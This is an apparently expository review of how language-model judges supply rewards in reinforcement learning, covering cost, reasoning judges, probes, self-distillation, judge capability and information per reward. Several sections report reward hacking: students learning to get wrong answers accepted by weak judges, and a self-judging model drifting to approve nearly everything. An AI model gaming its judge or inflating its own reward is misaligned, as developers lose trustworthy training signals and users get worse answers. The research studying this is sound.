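The two expensive judges scored one criterion per call and reasoned at medium length, while the others scored up to three and reasoned briefly. These settings explain only a small part of the difference in cost. Most of it comes from the price per token, since Claude Opus 4.6 used only 1.44 times as many tokens as Gemma 4 26B with the same settings. On an Nvidia H100 processor, Gemma 4 26B takes about half a second per answer, or 14 hours for all 96,000.

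Across medical, legal and financial tasks, students trained with Gemma 4 26B, a cheap judge, scored on average one point out of 100 below those trained with the best judge tested. Choosing the cheapest judge that agreed with leading models at least 80% of the time lost 2.7 points on average, and 6.2 points on one HealthBench test. But Plesner and colleagues selected Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results, and they trained no students with Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5, which might have produced better students.

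### Is reasoning worth the extra computation?

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. The models judged pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is known to be better, and saw each pair in both orders. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over four categories. Computation is relative to the plain judge without reasoning.

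| Method | Accuracy (%) | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| No reasoning, three runs combined | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| No reasoning, seven worked examples | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| No reasoning, with a rubric | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| No reasoning, with a reference answer | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Reasoning gave the largest gain and less than doubled the computation. The worked examples took a lot of computation because the judge had to read them with every pair. The reference answers took additional computation because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to write them.

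The average combines very different results across categories. Reasoning raised accuracy from 60.1% to 78.8% on difficult chat and from 77.1% to 96.1% on reasoning problems, but by only one point on ordinary chat. On safety questions, a rubric without reasoning did better than reasoning without a rubric (95.3% against 87.7%), probably because such judgments depend on applying a detailed policy. Even with reasoning, the 0.6-billion-parameter model was too weak a judge to reach 50%, the score for guessing, on either difficult chat or safety.

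The factor is only 1.8, even though the earlier example ranged from one written token to 4,096, because 4,096 is a limit rather than an average and the judge has to read both answers whether or not it reasons. The factor measures arithmetic operations rather than time. Because a model writes its tokens in sequence, reasoning can make a judge more than 1.8 times slower.

Jayarao and colleagues suggest using reasoning only for difficult cases, since both modes were right on 93% of ordinary chat pairs. A developer would need a way to recognise those cases during training. A probability of "Yes" near 0.5 is one possible signal, but a judge can also be confidently wrong. The study didn't train any students, and the Meta and Yale experiments showed that students can learn to deceive judges that reason.

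### Cheaper judging and what it gives up

One-token verdicts leave out the written analysis, but a small judge may not lose much without it. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested Qwen3 models on whether answers to science questions met given criteria. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally and has a maximum of 1. The first two columns use the original models, and the probe is a small classifier added to those models.

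| Judge size | Written verdict | Probability of "Yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 4 billion | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 8 billion | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The probe uses the numbers the model has computed internally by the end of the prompt, not the judge's words, to estimate the probability that the answer meets the criterion. The researchers trained the probe on verdicts from GPT-4o and left the language model unchanged. The results suggest that even the smallest model represents more about an answer's quality than its verdicts show.

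The 1.7-billion-parameter probe also worked as a reward in GRPO training, raising a student's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. When the reward came from the 8-billion-parameter model's written verdicts instead, the student reached 0.594 and judging took 10.7 times as long. The comparison shows that a modest amount of training can improve a judge more than a larger model does, but not that small judges are better in general, because the larger judge had no training for the task.

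Putting all the criteria in one call saves the most when the judge writes an analysis, because it writes one analysis instead of one for each of six criteria. It also lowers accuracy, because judges that see a whole list tend to overlook violations. Grouping criteria in threes, as Plesner and colleagues did, is a compromise.

Training a smaller judge takes extra compute, but developers can reuse the judge across runs. *DecomposeRL* (2026) trained a model to check claims by breaking them into questions. A run took 240 GPU-hours with a 32-billion-parameter judge (one GPU-hour is an hour on one processor) and 48 with eight judges of 400 million parameters each. Training the small judges took another 24 GPU-hours, so ten runs would take 504 GPU-hours in total, compared with 2,400 for the large judge. With the small judges, the student's accuracy was half a point lower on familiar material and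 about one point lower on two outside tests. VERIF's student also scored lower on two of three benchmarks with the 7-billion-parameter judge than with the large one.

Another option is to judge only some batches. Scoring every fifth batch, as Rodriguez and colleagues did for fluency, removes 80% of the judge calls. This approach suits a quality that changes slowly and has other rewards alongside it. If the judge is the only source of reward, GRPO can't learn from the unjudged batches.

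Running the judge and the student in parallel saves time but not computation. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that adding GPT-OSS-120B as a judge increased training time by 33%, from 8.8 to 11.7 hours. The number of processors also rose from four to five, so total computation increased by 66%, from 35.2 to 58.5 GPU-hours. The Meta and Yale experiments needed as many processors for the judge as for the student.

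In *SeekJudge* (2026), a system for training models to operate computers, most of the overhead was time spent waiting for the judge's verdicts. Its developers therefore ran the judge while the student was still producing other attempts. To reduce the waiting further, developers can let the student start its next batch before the last update is finished. The student then learns from answers written by a slightly older version of itself, which requires a correction to keep training stable.

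### Spending the computation on a teacher

A developer could use the same computation for on-policy distillation. In the example with 512 answers, a teacher would process about 360,000 tokens per step and generate none. If the teacher and the judge are the same size, this takes slightly less computation than a one-token judge, which also has to process the criteria. But the judge returns 512 scores, while the teacher returns a signal for each of the 256,000 tokens in the student's answers. Distillation therefore saves computation mainly because the student needs fewer answers and fewer steps.

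Lu cites a comparison by Qwen3's developers, who first trained a student to imitate a teacher's text and then continued training it in one of two ways. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

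Distillation gave better results with a tenth of the processor time. Lu tested this more directly in experiments that the company Thinking Machines published in October 2025. He trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched the teacher's performance in fewer than 10 steps. Lu estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less computation, partly because it worked with shorter answers and smaller batches.

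This figure excludes the cost of making the teacher, which here required the entire reinforcement learning run. If no suitable teacher exists, distillation adds to that cost instead of replacing it. Distillation saves money when a teacher is already available or several students can share one. Both comparisons cover subjects with known answers, so they provide little evidence on whether distillation has the same advantage for tone or style.

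Lu also compared on-policy distillation with imitating more of a teacher's text. To raise a student's AIME score from 60% to 70%, on-policy distillation needed about a ninth of the computation that imitation would need if the text already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher had to write it. Lu extrapolated the computation for imitation rather than training on the estimated two million examples.

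Large developers now combine reinforcement learning with distillation. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage with 8,192 answers per step, 16 for each prompt. In the distillation stage that followed, the student wrote 1,024 answers per step, one for each prompt. More answers per prompt brought no further benefit in tests. Each specialised teacher supplied the probabilities for its own subject.

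The results depended on the task. On GDPval, a test of professional work, the student's score rose from 28.9 to 46.7, close to the teacher's 49.5. The student had first trained briefly by imitation, and without that step it reached only 35.3. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, its score rose only from 25.6 to 26.7, although the teacher scored 32.1. NVIDIA suspects that the student rarely attempted the kind of reasoning that made the teacher better, so the teacher had few useful steps to reinforce.

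Training some of the teachers still required judges. One teacher specialised in conversation and was trained by reinforcement learning, with a judge that compared pairs of answers. NVIDIA had found that larger students increasingly exploited smaller judges, so for this teacher it built a new judge from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself, which made the judge as large as the student.

NVIDIA's next report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), describes a similar process. The Super model went through 120 steps of reinforcement learning, with about 983,000 answers in total, and then 70 steps of distillation, with about 56,000. The teachers had needed training too. The reasoning teacher alone wrote about 328,000 answers, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged those on mathematics and science. For the conversation teacher, NVIDIA trained the judge with a penalty for long reasoning. The penalty and a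 technique for predicting several tokens at once together made training substantially faster.

Some developers accept the higher cost of reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation from other companies' models, and the model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025.

### Letting a copy of the student read the rubric

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) removes the judge without bringing in a stronger teacher. The method relies on models writing much better answers when the rubric is in the prompt. With it, four Qwen models scored between 31 and 46 points higher out of 100 on medical and scientific questions. The method aims to train the student to write such answers without the rubric.

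The student writes one answer from the prompt alone. A frozen copy of the same model acts as the teacher and reads the prompt, the rubric and the student's answer. At each position in the answer, the copy calculates probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. For the tenants' notice, a copy that has read "apologises for the trouble" in the rubric would give "Sorry" a higher probability after the date, and the student would learn to do the same.

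The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities. It averages the two distributions, calculates the KL divergence of each from that average, and takes the mean of the two results. In the earlier example, the teacher gave "everyone", "all" and "neighbours" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student gave them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The average is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the two KL divergences are about 0.13 and 0.12, and their mean is about 0.125. Unlike the KL divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed about 0.69. The researchers also capped it so that extreme values would not dominate training.

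The comparison of this method with GRPO used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and GPT-5.4 to score the final student models. The table gives the gain in points, averaged across two medical and two scientific tests.

| Student | GRPO with a judge | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.3 | 4.5 |

Self-distillation did slightly better on average, but only because of its lead with Qwen3-8B. Most of these results come from single runs, and Rezaei and colleagues reasonably treat the two methods as about equal.

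GRPO used 16 answers per prompt and went through the prompts five times, so it needed 80 judge calls per prompt. The total was about 1.0 million calls for the medical questions and 1.6 million for the scientific ones, even though each call covered all the criteria for an answer. Self-distillation needed no judge calls, and the student wrote five answers per prompt instead of 80. The frozen copy still had to process every answer along with the rubric, but it didn't generate any text.

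Self-distillation also limited the padding that often comes with rubric rewards. At the end of training, Qwen2.5 students trained with GRPO wrote answers 1.6 to 2.3 times as long as the answers from students trained with self-distillation. A language model also counted the factual claims in medical answers from Qwen2.5-7B and judged whether they were true. The original model made about 5 false claims per answer, compared with 9 after self-distillation and 17 after GRPO.

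With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini, GRPO roughly tied on the medical questions (36.7 against 36.8) and scored higher on the scientific ones (39.2 against 35.9). The student is also limited to what its frozen copy can already do when shown the rubric. On the main tests in medicine, it gained about 20% of the improvement that came from showing the model the rubric, and in science about 11%. A developer can measure the improvement from the rubric before training, and if it is small, a judge is probably a better use of the money.

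When a model reasons before answering, the copy's reasoning may refer to a rubric that the student can't see. Rezaei and colleagues therefore trained only on the final answer, which raised scores by 2 to 4 points. In a related method, the copy sees extra information, such as the solution to a math problem. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* that this method made reasoning models worse on long chains of reasoning.

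## How capable must the judge be?

The most expensive judge in Plesner and colleagues' comparison cost over a thousand times as much as the cheapest, so developers have good reason to look for the weakest judge that still trains a good student. A weak judge might be enough on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

In a Countdown puzzle, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, finding (7 × 3) − 2 takes some searching, but checking it takes two steps of arithmetic. To check the total of a bill, however, a judge has to add the numbers again, which is the same work the student did.

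### A model can check what it cannot write

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to write them. The paper studies implicit reward models, which score an answer by how much more likely the model has become to write it. The score is β ln(current probability / original probability), where β is a fixed positive number. If training raises an answer's probability from one in a billion to two in a billion, the score is β ln 2, or about 0.69β.

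Such a model can raise an answer's score only by becoming more likely to write that answer, but the increase can be tiny. By the theorem, the model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ even if its total probability of writing a correct answer has grown by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With a margin of 0.69β, the factor is 2. A model that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of solving a problem could then recognise every correct solution and still have at most a two-in-a-billion chance of writing one.

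One experiment tested a model with one billion parameters on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. After training on pairs of one valid and one invalid route, the model picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, but it couldn't write a single valid route itself.

The theorem's proof constructs such a checker, so one can exist. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find it, or that an ordinary assistant will behave like it when asked whether an answer is correct. The model in the experiment had also learned from labelled examples of the task, and it ranked a fixed set of answers, whereas in GRPO the student keeps changing its answers in whatever direction the judge rewards.

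### A judge's approval can rise without accuracy

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested untrained judges under that kind of pressure, using the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters that had already learned from 2,000 worked solutions. They were matched with eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families to form 12 student-judge pairs. In all but one pair, the judge was at least as large as the student.

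The reference-free judges saw the problem and the student's solution but not the correct answer. They answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer was correct, without reasoning first. The reward came from the yes-or-no formula, adjusted for each judge. Training used GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, with eight answers to each of eight problems per step and no KL penalty.

In the table, AUC measures how well the judge told correct answers from wrong ones before training. It is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Depth of hacking is the rise in the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, divided by the largest rise possible. For example, the largest Qwen judge accepted 21.8% of the bigger student's wrong answers at first and 54% later, so the depth is (0.54 − 0.218)/(1 − 0.218), or 0.41. The columns for accepted and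 correct answers compare the start of training with step 150, on 200 held-out problems.

| Judge | Student | AUC | Accepted (%) | Correct (%) | Depth of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 68 to 100 | 33 to 9 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 57 to 91 | 33 to 25 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 47 to 58 | 33 to 33 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 60 to 91 | 33 to 11 | 0.83 |
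| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 60 to 88 | 33 to 30 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 62 to 100 | 33 to 2 | 0.99 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 59 to 94 | 33 to 21 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 78 to 99 | 61 to 43 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 69 to 90 | 61 to 59 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 66 to 78 | 61 to 61 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 65 to 93 | 61 to 44 | 0.80 |
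| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | Not recorded | 61 to 47 | 0.98 |

The judges accepted more answers in all 11 pairs with records, but the students didn't become more accurate. The largest average gain at any point in training was 3.7 percentage points, about the size of the sampling error. The students' accuracy collapsed with the weakest judges.

To find out whether the judges were the problem, Wang replaced them with a program that compared each answer with the known one, and repeated the training. The larger student gained 5.4 points, so the judges had caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller student gained 2.2 points, which could be chance. Its training may have been too short for any reward to help.

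The accuracy of the answers written during training would have misled a developer into thinking the judge was working. With the largest Qwen judge, the bigger student's accuracy on these answers rose from 50% to 72%. But students draw their tokens at random during training, while the test on 200 problems scored only the most probable answer. Wang checked four pairs at step 50 and found that the students had mostly become more likely to draw the answer they already favoured. In one pair, accuracy rose by 23 points for random draws but by only 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error, for the most probable answers.

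The wrong answers that fooled the judges looked like honest attempts and contained no trick phrase that a developer could block. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The student correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31. The total is 41, but the largest Qwen judge gave the solution 0.82 out of 1. Of 220 sampled answers that were accepted but had counted as wrong, 127 used a wrong method, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread the problem.

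### Does the judge's skill matter, or its lead over the student?

Judges that discriminated better were hacked less. Over the 12 pairs, the rank correlation between AUC and depth of hacking was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. A judge's size reliably predicted the depth of hacking only within a model family. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all paired with the smaller student, the depth was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

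A rival view is that how much more capable the judge is than the student matters more than the judge's skill alone. On this view, a judge good enough for a weak student would fail with a stronger one. Wang attributes the view to Kenton and colleagues, who argue that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the student, and to Engels and colleagues' model of oversight.

The two views are hard to separate because a better judge also has a larger lead over the same student. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, hacking became easier, which fits both views. Wang therefore compared judge-student pairs in which the better judge had the smaller lead. Wang defined the lead as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the student's accuracy, where the log-odds of p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a lead of 2.40 over the smaller student, and the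 7-billion-parameter one had a lead of 1.49 over the larger student.

Hacking reached a depth of 0.5 after about 26 steps with the judge whose lead was 2.40 and after about 90 steps with the other judge. It also eventually went about twice as deep with the first judge. If the lead mattered most, the first judge should have resisted hacking for at least as long as the other. A comparison between the two smaller Qwen judges gave the same result.

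Twelve pairs are too few to settle the question. Depth of hacking had a correlation of only −0.30 with the lead, but the interval for the difference between the two correlations just reaches zero. That interval should be wider, because many pairs share a judge or a student. Each pair also had only two to four training runs. Most importantly, the only judge smaller than its student solved the problems about as well as the student did (58.5% against 61%). The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the case that concerns Kenton and colleagues, in which the student is clearly better than its judge.

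### Why have other judges raised accuracy?

Shen and colleagues also took their continuous chain-of-thought reward from a one-word judge, but their reward improved results on GSM8K. Their judge ranked correct answers above wrong ones 88% of the time, about as often as Wang's largest Qwen judge, so the judge's skill alone doesn't explain the difference in results.

The number of questions may explain more of the difference. Shen and colleagues' judge beat checkable rewards only when it had a much larger collection of questions, whereas Wang's experiments covered just 1,200 problems in 150 steps. Shen and colleagues' students also answered with short programs, which prevented arithmetic slips like 5 + 8 + 28 = 31. That would remove about a quarter of the errors in Wang's sample, but wrong methods were more common, and programs can contain those too. The results also conflict less than they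 seem to, because some of Shen and colleagues' runs collapsed when the judge was the only source of reward. No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time.

Another possible explanation is that Wang's judges didn't reason before answering. *RLLM*, by Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues at Meta, used judges that wrote out their reasoning and then gave a 0 or a 1, again without seeing a correct answer. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers are hard for a program to compare. The table gives its average score on five mathematics competitions.

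| Judge | Student's score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, the same model as the student | 38.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | 43.4 |

The judge's size mattered less than one might expect. The Llama judge was more than four times the student's size and barely helped, while a judge no larger than the student added 3.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B did no better than a model about a quarter of its size.

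Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the judge needs to be clearly more capable than the student. They tried to train both Qwen judges to assess the student's answers. The large judge's accuracy rose from 70% to 81%, on a test where guessing gives 50%. The small one stayed at about 57%, and the student trained with it scored 37.8%, slightly lower than with the untrained version. But these experiments all used the same student, so the better judge was always further ahead of the student, and the results fit Wang's view just as well.

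The student also improved much less than the judge did. When the large judge improved by 11 points, the student's score rose by only 1.5 points. Another version of that judge saw the correct answers both in training and while judging. It reached 92% accuracy, but its student scored 43.2%, no better than the student whose judge didn't see the answers.

Apart from reasoning, the training differed from Wang's in lasting up to 1,000 steps and including a small KL penalty. The competition scores also came from answers sampled with some randomness, at a temperature of 0.6, so part of the gain could come from the student producing its most likely answers more often.

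### Judges go out of date

Whether training a judge helped the student depended on which model wrote the answers the judge trained on. Whitehouse and colleagues' best judge trained on answers from the student's own starting model. When the same judge trained on answers from a Llama model instead, the student scored 41.1%, and with answers from the stronger Qwen3-8B it scored 40.4%. Both scores are slightly below the 41.9% the student reached with the untrained judge.

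This is a problem for long training runs, because the student's answers change as it improves. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how well judges assess answers from better models. They collected answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems from weaker, mostly older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and from stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%. The judges saw one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model and had to pick the correct one. The researchers trained nine judges on the weaker models' answers, one for each combination of three base models and three training methods.

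All nine judges were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot, but the judges had also been trained on older answers. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers did better on those answers in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, and lost at most 3.3 points on the older ones.

A developer can update an old judge instead of training a new one from scratch each time. Singh and colleagues also continued training three of the old judges on the newer answers. Two of them came within a point of judges trained only on the newer answers, and the third was 3.3 points behind.

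Judges were also less accurate on questions they hadn't seen in training, in 17 of 18 comparisons and by as much as 10.2 points. The study compares different models, not one student at different stages of training. In reinforcement learning, the student is also rewarded for the errors its judge misses, so a judge's accuracy could fall faster than one would expect from these figures.

### When the judge has something to compare with

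A weaker judge may be enough if it doesn't have to work out the answer itself. When a research assistant cites a web page, for instance, the judge can read the page and compare it with the claim. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight judges on 624 cited claims, many containing deliberate errors. One claim cites a calculus textbook for the statement that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms. The textbook is relevant but says the sum is infinite, so it doesn't support the claim. The judges answered separate questions about relevance and support, and a person reviewed all the labels used as correct answers.

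Each judge received an F1 score, which is high only if the judge accepts most good citations and few bad ones. On relevance, the inexpensive GPT-5-mini scored highest, at 0.908. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.866 and cost about 23 times as much, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 0.700. On support, scores ranged from 0.649 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.750 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the uncertainty intervals all overlapped.

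Leung and colleagues conclude that checking citations doesn't require the most expensive model. The evidence is good for relevance but weaker for support, because only about 115 of the claims had real support and the intervals are therefore wide. Overlapping intervals don't show that the judges are equally good. But the relevance question also asked whether the page supported the claim, so some of the low relevance scores may come from judges that followed this wording.

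For training, the kind of error matters as much as the score. The judges caught most false claims, from about 86% of those with the subtlest changes to nearly 100% of those with the most obvious. But they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the claims that their sources supported. A student trained on such verdicts would often lose reward for citing correctly and might learn to cite less. Leung and colleagues trained no students, so this is a prediction. All the claims also came from a single document.

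In Whitehouse and colleagues' accuracy tests, a small judge given the correct answer was about as accurate as a much larger judge without it. Without the correct answer, Qwen3-1.7B judged 56.6% of answers correctly and Qwen3-32B judged 70.3%. With it, Qwen3-1.7B reached 70.6%. A developer who can't afford a larger judge may therefore do just as well by finding a reference for a small one to compare answers against.

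### Can a student judge itself?

If a task is much easier to check than to do, a student might be able to supply its own rewards. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *RLSR*) tried this with Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge was a frozen copy of the student and saw only the final answer, not the student's explanation.

On Countdown puzzles, the result depended on the judge's instructions. With three of the four versions tested, the student learned to exploit the judge, and the student's true score got worse. With the most explicit version, the student did not exploit the judge and improved by about 20%, as much as when a program checked the answers.

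Simonds and colleagues then turned to integration problems, where a judge can check an answer by differentiating it, which is usually much easier than integrating. The student practised on 9,000 problems generated by a model and reached 43% on the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a reported gain of 8%. The exam has only 20 problems, so each is worth five percentage points. Progress eventually stopped, and they suspect that the frozen judge had reached its limit.

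In another experiment, the judge, GPT-4o, scored 42% on the exam, while the student started at 50%. The student reached 67% and was still improving when the researchers stopped because of the cost. This is evidence that a judge doesn't need to be better than the student at the task itself, at least where answers are easy to check.

A frozen copy is a safe choice in one respect, because the student's training can't change it. Dash and colleagues tested a riskier arrangement called Soft-SVeRL, in which one model both writes and judges the answers, and both abilities change with every update. This saves the memory for a second model and lets the judge improve along with the student, but it also means the reward can rise without the answers getting better. Suppose a notice lacks an apology, and the model, asked whether it contains one, answers "yes" 40% of the time. Training could raise the reward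 by teaching the model to include an apology, or by teaching it to answer "yes" 90% of the time for the same notice.

Without safeguards, the model drifted towards answering "yes" to nearly everything. Its score on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps, while the reward it gave itself rose. Dash and colleagues identify a cause besides the shared updates. A model tends to be overconfident about the kinds of answers it writes most readily, which are the ones it has to judge.

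They added several safeguards:

- **Repeated votes.** The model judges each requirement three or eight times to reduce noise.
- **Practice at judging.** The model also trains on examples with known labels, which show it what meeting a requirement means. Its own recent answers can be added to these. If at least 75% of the votes on a requirement are "yes", the program labels it as met, and if at most 37.5% are "yes", as unmet. It leaves out anything in between.
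- **A penalty for saying "yes".** If an answer fails at least one requirement according to the votes, the penalty discourages "yes" votes on that answer.

The model then trains on a single objective, the reward for its answers plus a weighted reward for judging correctly, minus the weighted penalty. If a notice meets four of five requirements, the penalty also discourages the correct "yes" votes for those four. This may be why a smaller weight worked better.

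The table gives IFEval scores after 100 steps.

| Safeguards | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9 |
| Known labels, three votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.8 |
| Known labels, three votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.6 |
| Known labels and recent answers, three votes | 76.3 |
| Known labels and recent answers, eight votes | 77.0 |

The best version gained 3.1 points, or about 17 of the test's 541 prompts. Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge produced no gain in 200 steps, while using GPT-OSS-20B as a separate judge produced a gain of 8.5 points in the same number of steps. The runs with safeguards ended after 100 steps, but the collapse was measured over 400, so they don't show that the safeguards would keep working in longer training. Even the best version did not rely on the model's judgment alone, because the known labels had to come from outside the model.

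## Does the judge's knowledge still reach the student?

A student trained on scores never sees the judge's wording, but the scores depend on what the judge knows and prefers. How much of the judge's knowledge and preferences reaches the student depends on how much information a score can carry and on whether the student ever writes answers whose scores reflect them.

### How much can a score carry?

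A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only if yes and no are equally likely. If the judge accepts 90% of answers, a verdict carries about 0.47 bits on average, because a yes is predictable. A whole-number score from 0 to 10 carries up to 3.5 bits, and a full ranking of eight answers carries up to 15.3 bits for the group.

A teacher gives a signal on every token. When answers run to thousands of tokens, a model learns roughly a thousandth as much information per token from reinforcement learning as from imitation, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*. One of its experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, so the verdicts carried at most 320,000 bits, one per answer. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, the limit was about 5.3 million bits, which is less than a megabyte. The rewards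 in the mathematics experiment came from checking answers against known solutions, but the same limit applies to a judge's verdicts.

These small amounts add up. Suppose a judge accepts 55% of notices that begin with "Hi" and 45% of otherwise similar notices that don't. With ten notices of each kind, the typical random error in the difference is about 22 percentage points, enough to hide the judge's 10-point preference. With 5,000 of each kind, the error is about one point, and the preference is clear. GRPO never calculates this difference explicitly, but its updates accumulate in the same way, because random effects largely cancel while a consistent preference keeps pushing the student in one direction.

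A few bits can also change a student a great deal. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, and left the rest of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct unchanged. Training with GRPO, with a program checking the answers, raised the student's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised it to only 83%. According to the paper, a worked solution doesn't indicate which of its features matter, so the student has to absorb all of them, whereas a reward is tied to the features that affect success.

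The 15-point gain probably overstates the improvement, because the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K in another of the paper's set-ups. In that set-up, training 13 numbers raised the average over six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, still a large change. Those numbers take up only 26 bytes, which can't hold much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability. Morris and colleagues note that the original training data for Qwen models may have included similar problems.

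Counting bits doesn't prove that reinforcement learning can only bring out behaviour the model already has, since 320,000 bits would be enough for thousands of new facts. Some researchers do draw that conclusion, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) discusses their argument. Working out where a given reward leads gives a better explanation.

### When a reward turns the judge into a teacher

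With a KL penalty of weight β, training maximises the average, over the student's own answers, of

reward(y) − β log(student(y) / reference(y)),

where student(y) and reference(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to the whole answer y. The best possible student can be found by defining a target:

target(y) = reference(y) × exp(reward(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the sum of reference(y) × exp(reward(y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the target's probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

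reward(y) = β log(target(y) / reference(y)) + β log Z.

Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference and leaves β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of the student from the target. Z doesn't depend on the student, and the divergence is zero only when the student and the target are identical, so the best student is the target. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) uses the same formula to describe an ideal teacher, one that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has improved as far as possible.

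Now suppose β is 1 and the reward is log teacher(y) − log reference(y). The exponential of this reward is teacher(y)/reference(y), and multiplying by reference(y) leaves teacher(y), so the best student is an exact copy of the teacher. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this link to show that on-policy distillation is a special case of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. *An RL View of OPD* (2026) derives the same result token by token. It assumes that the teacher and the reference give a positive probability to every token the student might write, since the logarithm of zero is undefined.

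Suppose there are only three possible notices to the tenants: blunt, polite and warm. The reference usually writes the blunt notice, and the second model, which serves as teacher or judge, would usually write the warm one. The table shows the best student under four rewards. The yes-or-no judge rejects the blunt notice and accepts the other two.

| Model | Blunt | Polite | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
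| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Second model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Best student: log teacher − log reference, β = 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Best student: yes or no, β = 1 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
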